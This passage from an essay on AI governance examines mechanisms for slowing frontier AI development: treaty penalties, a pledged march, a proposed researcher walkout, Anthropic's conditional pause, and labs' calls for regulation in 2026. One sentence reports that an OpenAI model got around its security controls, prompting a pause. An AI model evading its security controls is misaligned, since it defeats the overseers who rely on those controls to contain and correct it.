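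The drafters answered that their first version had not dealt with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving the agreement. If the penalty was a loss of trade with the remaining members, a great power could still buy off members one by one at falling prices, as in the ten-member example. Deposits that members forfeit by leaving would work better, but governments would need to deposit very large sums where the great power could not seize or freeze them.

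They rely more on conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to tempt if it believed that even the best outcome of the race would be the end of its own state under American domination. This is plausible for the leaders who sign, but their successors may not share that belief.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the proposal's honesty about how much force it would take, but sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. The proposal would have middle powers threaten to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. Countries that depend on the United States for their defence would find that threat very hard to make, let alone carry out.

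### Conditional pledges

Private groups have tried something much smaller, a promise that takes effect when enough others make it.

| Pledge | Takes effect when | Who checks | Penalty for breach | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March in Washington | 100,000 people have pledged | Organisers count the pledges | None announced | 1,056 pledges by 31 May 2026 |
| Walkout by AI researchers | *N* employees at every leading lab have signed | A website would confirm where signers work, by a method still to be found | None proposed | A proposal only, made in May 2026 |
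| Anthropic's conditional pause | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | Not settled, though evaluators inside each company could do it | None | No joint pause by early December 2026 |

*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a web page from the campaign around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects pledges to march for a treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if they reach 100,000 pledges, because they think a small march could send the wrong message. At the end of May they had about 1 percent of that number, plus 1,896 sign-ups for updates only.

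This is an assurance contract without a deadline, so it never formally fails and the organisers could never owe anyone a refund bonus. They say that reaching the threshold could take months or years. Someone who doubts that it will succeed loses little by signing, but also has no reason to hurry. The promise is easier to keep than most of the refusals in this account, because a march takes a day and nobody has to keep refusing offers for months.

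*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a researchers' pledge in which each signer would stop work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading lab signed. The values of *N* and *K* are not yet set. The suggested list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each lab had an independent 90 percent chance of reaching *N* signers, all seven would do so only 48 percent of the time.

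A letter from the summer of 2026 suggests that 90 percent is far too hopeful for some of them. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including several senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to help develop the tools to slow AI down. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. On 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. At most 18 came from xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek combined, even though signing was a much smaller sacrifice than a walkout would be. A reader of the walkout proposal argued that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part, because the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind.

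Signers' names would stay secret until the pledge took effect, and the website would show a running count for each lab without naming the lab. This would make it hard for an employer to find the signers and offer them a raise or threaten to fire them. But nobody has worked out how to confirm that a person works at a lab without any risk that the lab finds out. Signers could also withdraw, so the count might fall just as it neared the threshold.

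The only pressure on defectors is that the names would become public once the walkout began, so colleagues could see who had gone back to work. The proposal acknowledges that those who keep their word might lose their pay or their jobs. Foreign staff on some American work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A company could offer to take back the first few to return, much as TWA rewarded flight attendants who abandoned their strike. The walkout would need at least a strike fund, and its proposer has said that they cannot lead the project.

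### Companies that would slow down if others did

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which was a conditional pledge with an undefined threshold. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the risk that a lab slowing down alone would lose to its rivals. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the pledge, arguing that one of the rivals would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to keep it. A condition that every competitor must meet does give each one a veto. A company can also make such a pledge without giving anything up, so the pledge reveals little about what the company would do if the others agreed.

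In September the companies moved closer to naming someone who could check on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same within hours, according to *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026). In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest labs in a single day.

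The evaluators are the most useful part of this for a coalition because they could tell rivals whether a company had stopped a training run, which an outsider cannot see. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, a reference to the kind of competition-law risk that Felstead describes.

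The slowdowns that followed did not depend on what anyone else did. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its security controls. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

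On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies should slow down. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he considers this delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

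Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, is somewhat better evidence of the delay. It mentioned a postponement of more than a month, and a company can face legal penalties for lying in a prospectus but only embarrassment for breaking a promise in an essay. The blog therefore accepts that something was delayed, but not that anyone can verify the dates.

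These delays show that a leading company will accept some disadvantage without a promise from its rivals, but not how much. Neither company promised to wait until the others had caught up on safety, and a rival that kept working gained the time they gave up. OpenAI has asked for common standards so that companies do not fall behind by spending longer on testing.

Both companies now want the government to provide the enforcement that a voluntary coalition lacks. Amodei asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and to let officials block dangerous training runs. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, because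 large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones. There was no new law eleven weeks after the first essay, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made one more likely.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, and he supports three bills that would tighten the restrictions. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a country that joins keeps its access to chips for approved purposes. Export controls may slow Chinese companies down, but if the controls stay in place whatever China agrees to, they give its government no extra reason to sign, unlike the tariffs in the climate models.
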